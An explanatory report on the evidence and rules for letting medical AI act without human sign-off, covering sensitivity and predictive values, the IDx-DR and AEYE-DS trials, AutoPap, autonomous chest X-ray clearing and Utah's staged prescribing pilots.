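# When AI may act without human sign-off in medicine and in review work: performance standards, monitoring and withdrawal

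## What acting without sign-off means and how errors are counted

Autonomous AI, in medicine and in review work, is software whose decision takes effect without a qualified person approving it. Most medical AI still needs that approval. For example, a program that marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan passes its mark to a radiologist, who looks at the scan, has a chance to notice if the mark is wrong, and decides what to tell the patient. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested an autonomous AI that examines people with diabetes for eye disease at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. On the days when the clinic acted on the AI's answers, 494 patients took the exam. The AI cleared 331 of them, and their visits ended there, with no specialist involved.

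In a sign-off, a qualified person, such as a radiologist, approves a single AI decision before it takes effect. AI that only advises the person who decides is assistive. Regulators, insurers and courts increasingly have to decide what evidence to require before a system may act without sign-off, whether it diagnoses, renews prescriptions, reviews insurance claims or sorts documents for a lawsuit.

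### Four arrangements of review

Human review can be reduced in stages, as a Utah pilot is meant to do with Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, clinicians review only a random sample. In the last stage of another Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health starts patients on acne treatment, a physician reads 10% of each month's prescriptions plus every case with a side effect or a handover, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). At the Bangladeshi clinic, a retina expert's gradings were used to score the AI for the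 research, but nobody had to look again at a cleared patient as part of that patient's care.

In this report, only approval beforehand counts as sign-off. People also use "human oversight" for later review and random sampling, but the three protect against different things. A physician who reads a renewal before it goes out can stop a bad one. A physician who reads it days later can telephone the patient, perhaps in time. A 10% random sample leaves about nine in ten bad prescriptions unread, so it does little for any one patient, but the operator can use it to see whether errors are becoming more common. Doctronic was still in Phase One in April 2026, so its AI was not yet autonomous.

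A clinic can also run an AI on live cases and record its outputs without using them. This is called shadow deployment, and it lets the clinic count errors before any patient depends on the answers. For example, on the Bangladeshi trial's control days, another 499 patients took the AI exam, but all of them still saw the specialist as usual, and the specialists did not know which kind of day it was.

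An autonomous system can defer a case, which means handing it to a person instead of deciding it. In Bangladesh the AI returned "insufficient quality" for 23 of the 494 patients, and those patients saw the specialist instead. Written rules require other deferrals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medication in Utah, must pass a patient to a clinician at signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or whenever the patient asks.

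### Counting errors

Counting errors requires first choosing a reference standard, which is what will be treated as the truth. Abramoff and colleagues sort reference standards into levels. Level 1 requires grading standards with a proven link to how the disease later progresses. Their Bangladeshi accuracy figures rely on human graders, which they place at level 4.

The comparator is the person, panel or existing service whose performance the AI must match or beat. It is distinct from the reference standard. If a study takes ophthalmologists' readings as the truth, the AI cannot outperform those ophthalmologists, because every disagreement counts as the AI's error. To find out which is better, researchers must score both the AI and the ophthalmologists against a separate reference standard.

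A system that answers yes or no can miss a case or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags (document reviewers call this recall). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Abramoff and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% for the Bangladeshi patients.

A patient who wants to know how likely their result is to be right needs the predictive values, not the sensitivity or specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't. Both depend on how common the condition is among the people tested. For example, a device with sensitivity and specificity of 90% might test 1,000 people in a group where 20% are ill, and then 1,000 in a group where 2% are.

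| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 2 |
| Well and cleared | 720 | 882 |
| Well and flagged (false alarms) | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 720 of 740, or 97% | 882 of 884, or 99.8% |

The device has not changed, but a positive result is right about two times in three in the first group and about one time in six in the second. In general, with *p* for the share of people who are ill:

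positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. So a result from a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, does not carry over to mass screening, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may also get worse, since screening tends to find milder illness that is harder to see.

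When an AI acts alone, the two kinds of error also have different consequences. In Bangladesh, a falsely flagged patient saw a specialist, who could correct the error but had to spend clinic time doing so, while a missed patient did not see a specialist at all. The trial did not report how many patients were missed, but its published rates imply that about a fifth of all its patients had eye disease that needed a specialist, including five or six of the 331 whose visits ended with the AI's result. Whether that is too many depends on what would have happened without the AI, since specialists also miss cases and this clinic had far more patients than it could see. Using the AI raised the number of completed visits by people with diabetes from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist hour.

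A single "percentage correct" hides all of this. In the group where 2% are ill, a device that cleared everybody would be right 98% of the time and find none of the 20 ill people. The Utah pilots rely on the agreement rate, which has the same weakness. It is the share of AI decisions that a reviewing professional says they would also have made. Legion's AI has to exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests. If only one request in a hundred should be refused, an AI that renewed everything would probably pass that stage. The agreement rate becomes informative once reviewers report it separately for the requests that should have been refused.

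Deferral also complicates the count. Suppose the device in the example deferred the 20 ill people it would have missed to clinicians. Its sensitivity on the cases it decided would rise to 100%, and the patients would be better off. But a device can also score well by deferring anything slightly difficult, which leaves clinicians with most of their original work. A sensitivity figure that excludes deferred cases therefore means little unless the share of cases deferred is reported with it.

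### A fixed goal, or no worse than a comparator

One way to decide how good is good enough is to set a performance goal, a fixed score that the system must reach, before the trial starts. Scoring above the goal is usually not sufficient, because a small trial can produce a high score by chance. Statisticians therefore check whether the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is above the goal. The interval around the Bangladeshi sensitivity of 93.9% ran from 90.5% to 97.2%, so that result would have beaten a goal of 90% but not one of 92%, even though 93.9% is above both.

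The alternative is to measure the AI against a comparator. Requiring the AI to do better may be too demanding when its appeal is that it is quicker or cheaper, and no trial can prove that two performances are exactly equal. Researchers therefore choose a margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and test whether the data rule out the AI being worse by more than that. If they do, the AI is non-inferior. Suppose doctors find 88% of cases and the AI finds 87%. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the AI passes. A smaller trial with the same scores might give an interval from 9 points worse to 7 points better. The AI would then fail because there is too little data to rule out a shortfall of more than 5 points, even though nobody has shown that it is worse.

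A device can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. If the goal is 80%, an AI that finds 86% of cases passes comfortably in a large enough trial, but if doctors find 92%, it fails the non-inferiority test at a 5-point margin. If doctors find only 65%, an AI that finds 68% can pass the non-inferiority test and still fall well short of the goal. Setting the margin means judging how much worse performance would be tolerable, and in return for what, which statistics cannot determine.

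Abramoff and colleagues define productivity to count only visits whose quality is non-inferior to a human expert's. They rely largely on earlier trials in the United States to support their claim that their AI meets this condition, and say it was more accurate than specialists in those trials.

### How medical devices reach the market

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, with stricter requirements for higher-risk products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market. A 510(k) notification, the usual route for moderate-risk devices, requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor. Premarket approval is for high-risk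 devices and requires clinical evidence. By September 2026 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had reached 1,614, of which 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). None of them uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The list includes both assistive and autonomous devices, and MedTech Dive notes that it is not exhaustive because the FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries.

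A device's place on that list is weak evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Nearly all the others lack public evidence about what happened to patients, though they may still have been tested, because makers can also give the FDA accuracy studies that never appear in a registry.

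The 21st Century Cures Act exempts from FDA review certain programs that make recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently check the basis for them. An AI whose answers take effect unread is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because no professional checks them.

A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements, and it lets the maker sell the product throughout the EU. No central agency comparable to the FDA grants it. For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national government, must first assess the product and the maker's evidence.

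Utah permits its prescribing pilots in another way, by not enforcing certain professional-licensing rules for a limited term. The company remains liable if a patient is harmed, at least under Legion's agreement. Insurance review and legal document review have their own rules.

### Six views

The people who write these rules and run these trials hold roughly six positions on when an AI should be allowed to decide alone. The most established is that it should first meet a fixed accuracy standard in a trial, as the first autonomous diagnostic device did before the FDA authorised it in 2018. A more cautious version lets the AI decide only the cases where its confidence is highest and sends the rest to people. Others would examine AI much as medical schools and licensing boards examine doctors, an idea the FDA raised for generative devices in an August 2026 discussion paper. Utah's pilots have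 the AI earn independence in stages under professional supervision. Opponents of all these approaches want a qualified person to keep signing off, especially on decisions to refuse someone care. Document reviewers have long used another approach, letting individual decisions stand and drawing random samples of the finished work to estimate how much the system missed.

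## Permission after a trial against a fixed accuracy bar

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, if it is found early, so they advise people with diabetes to have regular eye exams. Fewer than half of those in the United States do. In April 2018 the FDA allowed the company IDx to sell IDx-DR, software that reads retinal photographs in primary care clinics and decides, without a clinician looking at the pictures, whether the patient needs an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

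Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx, is the best-known advocate of granting AI independence based on a trial like the one behind that decision. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that "responsible and safe implementation in primary care requires autonomy". Their reason is that a primary care clinic usually has nobody comfortable judging a retina. The clinic can send the pictures to a remote specialist, but the answer arrives after the patient has gone home. Abràmoff and colleagues say in their report on the Bangladeshi clinic that only 30% of patients complete their care under such arrangements. Requiring a specialist to sign off each reading would bring back the shortage that the software is meant to relieve.

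Advocates therefore want the assurance to come from the trial. The maker and the regulator agree on a pass mark beforehand, ordinary clinic staff operate the system on the kind of patients it is for, and independent experts with better equipment determine the correct diagnoses. A system that passes works without human sign-off from its first day on the market. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025) add in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* that doctors hardly ever face such a test, since nobody measures their diagnostic accuracy outside research studies and malpractice investigations.

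### The IDx-DR trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. None had a diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye, and their only training was four hours at the start.

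An operator took two photographs of each eye, and the software checked whether they were good enough to read. If they weren't, the operator could make up to three attempts in all, then widen the pupils with drops and make up to three more. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops before the software could give a result. When the photographs were good enough, the software reported whether the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, the stage at which American guidelines advise a specialist's evaluation.

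During the same visit, a professional photographer used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography scan, which reveals swelling by showing the thickness of the retina. The images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades eye images for major clinical trials. Three readers there graded the photographs without knowing the AI's result, and their majority grade became the reference standard.

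Because IDx paid for the trial, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the company from accessing the images and results until the trial ended.

Too few early participants had the disease to measure sensitivity well, so partway through the trial the practices began to seek out people with high blood sugar, as the protocol allowed. Of the 819 participants in the main analysis, 319 were recruited this way. Of those 319, 101 (32%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. The researchers adjusted the specificity, but not the sensitivity, for this change in recruitment.

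The AI found 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity, after statistical modelling, was 87.2%, and the specificity was 90.7%. The AI missed 25 people, about one in 23 of those it cleared, and most of them had milder disease. It flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and missed one of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. When the researchers also counted swelling that only the scan revealed, it missed four of 51.

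The software gave an answer for 96.1% of the participants whom the reading centre could grade. It could not read the images of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. The process as a whole catches 183 of 208 cases (88%) if clinics refer those 33, as the device's instructions require, and 173 (83%) if clinics let them go home. Unreadable images may also be more common in everyday use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 12% to 43% with cameras that photograph the eye without drops.

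### Why a lower bound of 81.8% passed

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The paper's abstract gives the endpoint as 85% and reports that the AI exceeded it, which is true only of the central estimate. A true sensitivity of 82% or 84% would also fit the data.

According to the statistics section, though, the trial had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%; the interval did not have to lie above 85%. The trial would succeed only if the data rejected both of these null hypotheses in one-sided tests at the 2.5% level, which is equivalent to requiring the lower end of each 95% interval to be above its threshold. The lower ends were 81.8% for sensitivity and 88.3% for specificity, so the device passed.

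The 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity were the alternative hypotheses, meaning the performance the planners assumed when they worked out how many people to enrol. They calculated that if the AI's true sensitivity was 85%, the trial would need 149 people with the disease to have at least an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%. A trial that had to prove a sensitivity above 85% would nearly always fail a device whose true sensitivity was exactly 85%, because its measured sensitivity would fall below 85% about half the time and would seldom be far enough above it.

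The choice greatly affects how many cases an AI must find to pass. Finding about 161 of the 198 diseased participants, or 81%, would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower. Ruling out 85% or lower would have required finding about 179, or 90%. IDx-DR found 173, or 87%, so it passed the easier test comfortably but would have failed the harder one. The trial is strong evidence that the device finds at least four in five cases, but it doesn't establish that the device finds at least 85%.

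The main analysis also left out 40 participants whom the reading centre had not fully graded. The researchers repeated the calculation assuming the AI was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower end of 76.7%, so the device would still have passed.

### The conditions the FDA attached

IDx filed its De Novo request in January 2018, and the FDA decided three months later. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the device to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. A clinic must immediately refer a patient with a positive result. If the software gives no result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient. If the result is negative, the software's instruction is to rescreen in 12 months, as quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

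Because IDx-DR had no predecessor, the order also created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, with requirements that every later product in it must meet. They now appear in the online federal code, under eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. A maker must:

- document the algorithm, the hazards it could create and its protection against cyberattack;
- test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals;
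- measure how far results vary with the operator and the camera;
- provide training, and test its effect on the people who take it;
- set out in a protocol how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- publish the trial results in the labelling, and warn that the device screens for nothing beyond its stated purpose.

A change to IDx-DR that is large enough to meet the protocol's definition requires a new submission to the FDA before release. The list includes neither a minimum accuracy nor a duty to keep measuring accuracy once clinics are using the device.

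The FDA gave two main reasons for accepting that the AI would miss some people. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening offers another chance to find it, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist every year anyway. The second reason is in tension with the argument for the device, which is that most patients don't make those yearly visits. The first depends on whether a later screening would find what an earlier one missed. In a separate test, operators took 24 people through the whole process ten times each, and for 23 of them every readable set of photographs produced the same answer. This consistency is desirable, but it also suggests that the AI will probably miss the same patient next year if the eye looks the same. Patients are protected mainly because disease is easier to see as it worsens. On the reading centre's severity scale, referral starts at level 35, and the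 AI missed nobody at level 43 or above.

### Later devices and a moving bar

Later makers could use the 510(k) route instead of De Novo by comparing their products with IDx-DR. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020. Hanhart and colleagues report that in its main trial, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for more than mild retinopathy. It also gives a separate result for disease that threatens sight. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS followed in 2022. The newest is iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 2 July.

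The regulation sets no accuracy figure, so the pass mark can differ from one trial to the next. The FDA's summary for AEYE-DS, in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, describes a trial much like the earlier one, with novice operators and an independent reading centre, but with considerably higher pass marks.

| | IDx-DR (2018) | AEYE-DS (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the disease | 198 | 57 |
| Sensitivity the lower end had to exceed | 75% | 82% |
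| Sensitivity found (lower end) | 87.2% (81.8%) | 93.0% (83.3%) |
| Specificity the lower end had to exceed | 77.5% | 87% |
| Specificity found (lower end) | 90.7% (88.3%) | 91.4% (88.2%) |

IDx-DR would have failed the sensitivity requirement set for AEYE-DS, because the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.2 percentage points below the goal. AEYE-DS itself passed narrowly. It missed four of its 57 participants with disease, and a fifth miss would have reduced the lower end of its interval to about 81%, below the goal.

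Two years later AEYE Health applied to use the same software with a handheld camera, citing two more American studies. The sensitivities were 92% and 93%, but each study had only about 40 people with the disease, and the lower confidence bounds were 79% and 80%. The FDA (2024) cleared the combination, although neither study would have met the 82% goal from 2022. Hunt and colleagues describe the regulatory expectation differently, as a lower bound above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

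Critics can fairly call the bar a negotiated number. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR describes the 85% and 82.5% thresholds as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, so the number of patients the company expected to recruit helped to determine them. Advocates can reply that any pass mark involves judgement, and that fixing it in advance stops a maker from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. They also point to earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against the same severity scale, below even the lowest of these bars. How fair that comparison is depends on the reference standard. Fixing the bar in advance does help keep each trial honest, but a clinic still learns rather little about a device's accuracy from the label "FDA-cleared" and has to look up the confidence interval.

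It also has to look up the predictive values. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of positive results were correct, but the trial had sought out people with high blood sugar, which raised the share with the disease. The handheld AEYE-DS studies did no such recruiting. About 12% of their participants had the disease, and 68% and 53% of positive results were correct. At that prevalence, IDx-DR's published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 56% of its positive results would be correct. A false positive sends the patient to an eye exam that guidelines recommend anyway, so it does fairly little harm where specialists have time.

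Permission also applies to a particular version of the software used with particular cameras. When Eyenuk changed the part of EyeArt that judges image quality and wanted to add a camera, it ran a new study with 171 people in the accuracy analysis. The updated software detected more than mild retinopathy in 68 of 72 affected eyes with the new camera and 70 of 73 with the old ones, according to the FDA's clearance documents (2023).

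### Whether independence helped a clinic

An accuracy trial can't show that letting the AI act alone does any good. The Bangladeshi trial tested this by randomising 105 clinic days, and the clinic acted on the AI's results on 51 of them. The rise in completed visits by people with diabetes came entirely from the 331 patients the AI cleared. Specialists saw 1.12 people with diabetes an hour both on the AI days (858 in 763 hours) and on the others (920 in 819 hours). Requiring sign-off would have removed much of the gain, because a specialist would have had to look at each of the 331.

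The specialists' work changed. Trial participants who still needed a specialist after the AI exam had an average medical complexity score of 2.80, compared with 1.06 on control days, when every participant saw a specialist. Across all the clinic's patients, with and without diabetes, visits rose from 3.36 to 4.05 an hour.

The trial took place in one health system with three specialists, where somebody was always waiting to take a freed place. A clinic that works by appointment would have to add slots to see any benefit. The extra visits also did not lead to more treatment. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with the AI and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

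This trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight, and Hanhart and colleagues make the same criticism of the field, where studies mostly report accuracy and efficiency. They cite ACCESS, a randomised trial published in 2024, in which autonomous screening in primary care led more young people with diabetes to follow up with an eye doctor. That result is closer to a health benefit than a count of visits, but it does not show that the screening benefited anyone's vision.

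### General models on the same task

Companies built IDx-DR and its successors for one job, but general-purpose models that accept images can attempt it without special training. Hunt and colleagues tested four such models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini) on photographs from Messidor-2, a public collection of retinal images with expert grades.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would reach 1. GPT-4o had the highest AUC of the AI systems, at 0.83, while retina specialists scored an estimated 0.94 on the same images.

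The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold until the lower end of its sensitivity interval reached 80%. At that setting, the best version of GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 88% but a specificity of 63%, so it would have sent more than a third of healthy patients to a specialist. GPT-4o-mini and Grok would have sent at least seven in ten. The researchers could not do this calculation from Gemini's outputs. Without the adjustment, GPT-4o found 54% to 63% of cases, depending on its instructions.

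Even these scores may overstate the models' performance. The images and their grades were public, so the training data could have included them, and the reference standard was less demanding than the one in the IDx-DR trial. Hunt and colleagues estimate that such a standard usually inflates performance by 10% to 30%.

All four models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are a poor guide to what a general model could do in late 2026. A newer model could take the same test and, in principle, go on to a full trial in primary care. The rules on changes may be harder to meet, because they are written for makers who control their software and can say when it has changed. A clinic that uses a general model through its developer's service may not have that control. Hunt and colleagues suggest that medical boards might instead license general models for specific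 tasks, but worry that this would hold the models only to the standard of an average clinician, when purpose-built devices can do better.

### A narrow task with few imitators

IDx-DR tests only for diabetic retinopathy, so a patient with a clear result can still have another eye disease. In the trial, the reading centre noted enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, and IDx-DR would have referred only five of them to a specialist. It flagged 13 of the 26 participants with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. They explain that the trial was not designed to measure detection of these other conditions because the evidence for screening is strong for retinopathy but lacking for the others.

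The FDA responded with a warning in the labelling that people with diabetes still need glaucoma checks. The trial did not test whether patients who are told their result is negative go on to have these checks. As of May 2026, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for these devices listed one adverse-event report, from 2025, concerning glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Such a report doesn't establish that the device was at fault. But the low total isn't very reassuring, because a patient whom the AI wrongly clears may not find out for years and may never connect their loss of sight with the test.

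This narrowness also made a decisive trial possible. There were two answers to score, an accepted severity scale to score them on, and a reading centre with long experience of doing so. The disease usually progresses slowly enough to allow another test, and the next step after a positive result is an ordinary appointment. Hunt and colleagues call ophthalmology a "uniquely mature setting" for this kind of assessment.

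That may help explain why only four makers had cleared products in the retinal category by July 2026, more than eight years after the first order. IDx accepts contractual liability for its AI's errors, and its maker reports use in over 1,000 clinics. Yet Hunt and colleagues estimate that the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. They blame the complexity, uncertainty and risk of regulation, and say the necessary studies often cost tens of millions of dollars. Cheaper trials would help in fields that have a comparable reference standard. They would help less with a task such as renewing a prescription, where the right answer depends on the patient's history and circumstances and there is no reading centre to supply it.

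## Permission only for the cases the AI is surest about

IDx-DR gives a result for every patient whose photographs it can read, including borderline cases. Under the more cautious approach, the system scores every case, closes those that pass a strict threshold without human sign-off, and refers the rest to a human. The cases it closes are usually the normal ones, because most people in a screening programme are healthy and need nothing further.

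The technical step from advice to this kind of autonomy can be small, as Schalekamp and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*. They took a commercial product that scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, such as fluid around the lung, and subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a measure of "normality". An X-ray whose highest score was 8 had a normality of 92, and it counted as normal if 92 was above the threshold. An X-ray can get a high normality score even when it shows a disease that isn't among the ten, because that disease may not raise any of the scores.

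The threshold determines how much work the AI removes and how much disease it misses. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 are abnormal, and considers three settings of the same system. These figures are invented but similar to those in published studies.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| Specificity | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Normal X-rays cleared | 2,400 | 4,000 | 5,600 |
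| Abnormal X-rays cleared (missed) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of all X-rays removed from the workload | 24% | 40% | 57% |
| Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | 1 in 241 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 57 |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting saves radiologists from reading another 1,630 X-rays, and one in 54 of those is a miss. The next move saves them from reading 1,660 more, and one in 28 is a miss. The bottom row understates this increase in the share of misses because it averages the doubtful X-rays with the easy ones, so a hospital choosing a threshold should look at the additional cases separately.

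A specificity of 30% would be very poor for IDx-DR, which would then send most healthy patients to an extra appointment. A low specificity matters much less here, because a normal X-ray that the AI defers gets the same reading it would have had without the AI.

### AutoPap

The FDA let a machine close cases on its own 20 years before IDx-DR, the device with which accounts of autonomous diagnosis usually start. NeoPath's AutoPap examined Pap smears, which are slides of cervical cells that laboratory staff search for signs of cancer and its precursors. According to the approval record, FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the device identifies up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review.

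The record also lists limits on AutoPap's use. It had to select at least 15% of slides for a second manual review, so some of the labour it saved went to rechecking the slides it rated most suspicious. Laboratories could use it only on conventionally prepared slides that they had not designated "high risk". Trained staff had to operate it under a qualified supervisor.

The FDA's advisory panel rejected NeoPath's first application for this permission in September 1996, and the company returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than existing practice. That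 comparison covered the whole arrangement, including the extra manual reviews, so it doesn't establish how safe it was to leave some slides unread.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a large British trial, did examine the unread slides. Laboratories read samples from 48,271 women both by hand and with the help of one of two machines. One machine, AutoPap's successor, marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review. Those slides accounted for 3.1% of the detected cases of serious precancer or worse, so a cleared slide was about one-seventh as likely as an average slide to come from a woman with the disease.

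The machines did worse when they assisted human readers. For the other slides, they showed staff the areas most likely to be abnormal, and this assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than reading by hand. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormality but the person had not recognised it. Kitchener and colleagues advised against assisted reading but judged the "no further review" category, which no person read, very reliable.

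### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first such certificate in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class, and examine whether Britain should follow. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

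The studies they cite report sensitivities above 99% at thresholds chosen for autonomous use, with specificities of 28% to 67%. At those settings, the AI would clear about three to seven of every ten normal X-rays. How much work that saves depends on how many of a hospital's X-rays are normal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and published or reconstructed the counts for each. Five of these studies show how widely the results vary.

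| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by the AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 9% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 1 in 13 |
| East Kent hospitals, UK | 993 | 50% | 39% | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 1 in 130 |
| Korean health screening | 5,887 | 11% | 43% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 1 in 140 |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 13% | 53% | 18 of 225 (8%) | 1 in 49 |
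| Indian healthcare sites | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1 in 1,000 |

The Danish AI missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal because most of the patients had an abnormality. The Indian AI was right about 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared but missed a third of the disease. A regulator that looked only at sensitivity would overrate the Danish AI, and one that looked only at negative predictive value would overrate the Indian AI by much more.

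Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their pooled sensitivity of 97.8% is below the 99% that advocates usually have in mind, and the interval around their pooled specificity, 53% to 99.7%, is too wide to be very useful. The most impressive study in the review is their own, from Moscow, in which the AI cleared 55% of 575,549 X-rays, missing 290 abnormal ones and raising no false alarms. These counts imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study probably counted every X-ray the AI deferred as abnormal, which would make false alarms impossible by definition. The miss rate, about one in 1,100 cleared X-rays, is more informative.

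Part of the variation comes from how each study defines "normal". An old, healed lung scar is abnormal in one study and normal in another. A looser definition lets the AI clear more X-rays without any change to the software, so Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals start using these systems.

They also propose that an autonomous system should be non-inferior to the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for chest X-ray reporting, which describe the competence expected of human reporters. That is a sensible starting point, but they do not suggest a margin. Also, because people report the whole range of X-rays and the AI reports only the easiest, an AI could match a person's overall error rate while doing worse than that person would on the same easy X-rays. A fair test would compare the two on the X-rays the AI proposes to clear.

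No hospital in the UK can yet use a system this way. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report. They also define reporting as a clinical evaluation, which takes account of why the patient had the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and an AI given only the image would have no basis for recommending one. Data protection law may also give patients a right to opt out. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

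### Moles and mammograms

Britain lets an AI clear some suspicious skin lesions. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses a magnified photograph of the lesion, and hospitals that use it autonomously can discharge patients with a benign result without a dermatologist reviewing the case. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. The rule that stops autonomous X-ray reports does not apply to DERM because a photograph involves no radiation.

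Breast screening offers a larger saving. In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% of mammograms are normal. A Spanish trial led from Córdoba compared this double reading with a strategy in which ScreenPoint's Transpara software cleared the examinations it scored as low-risk without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The trial included 31,301 women, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

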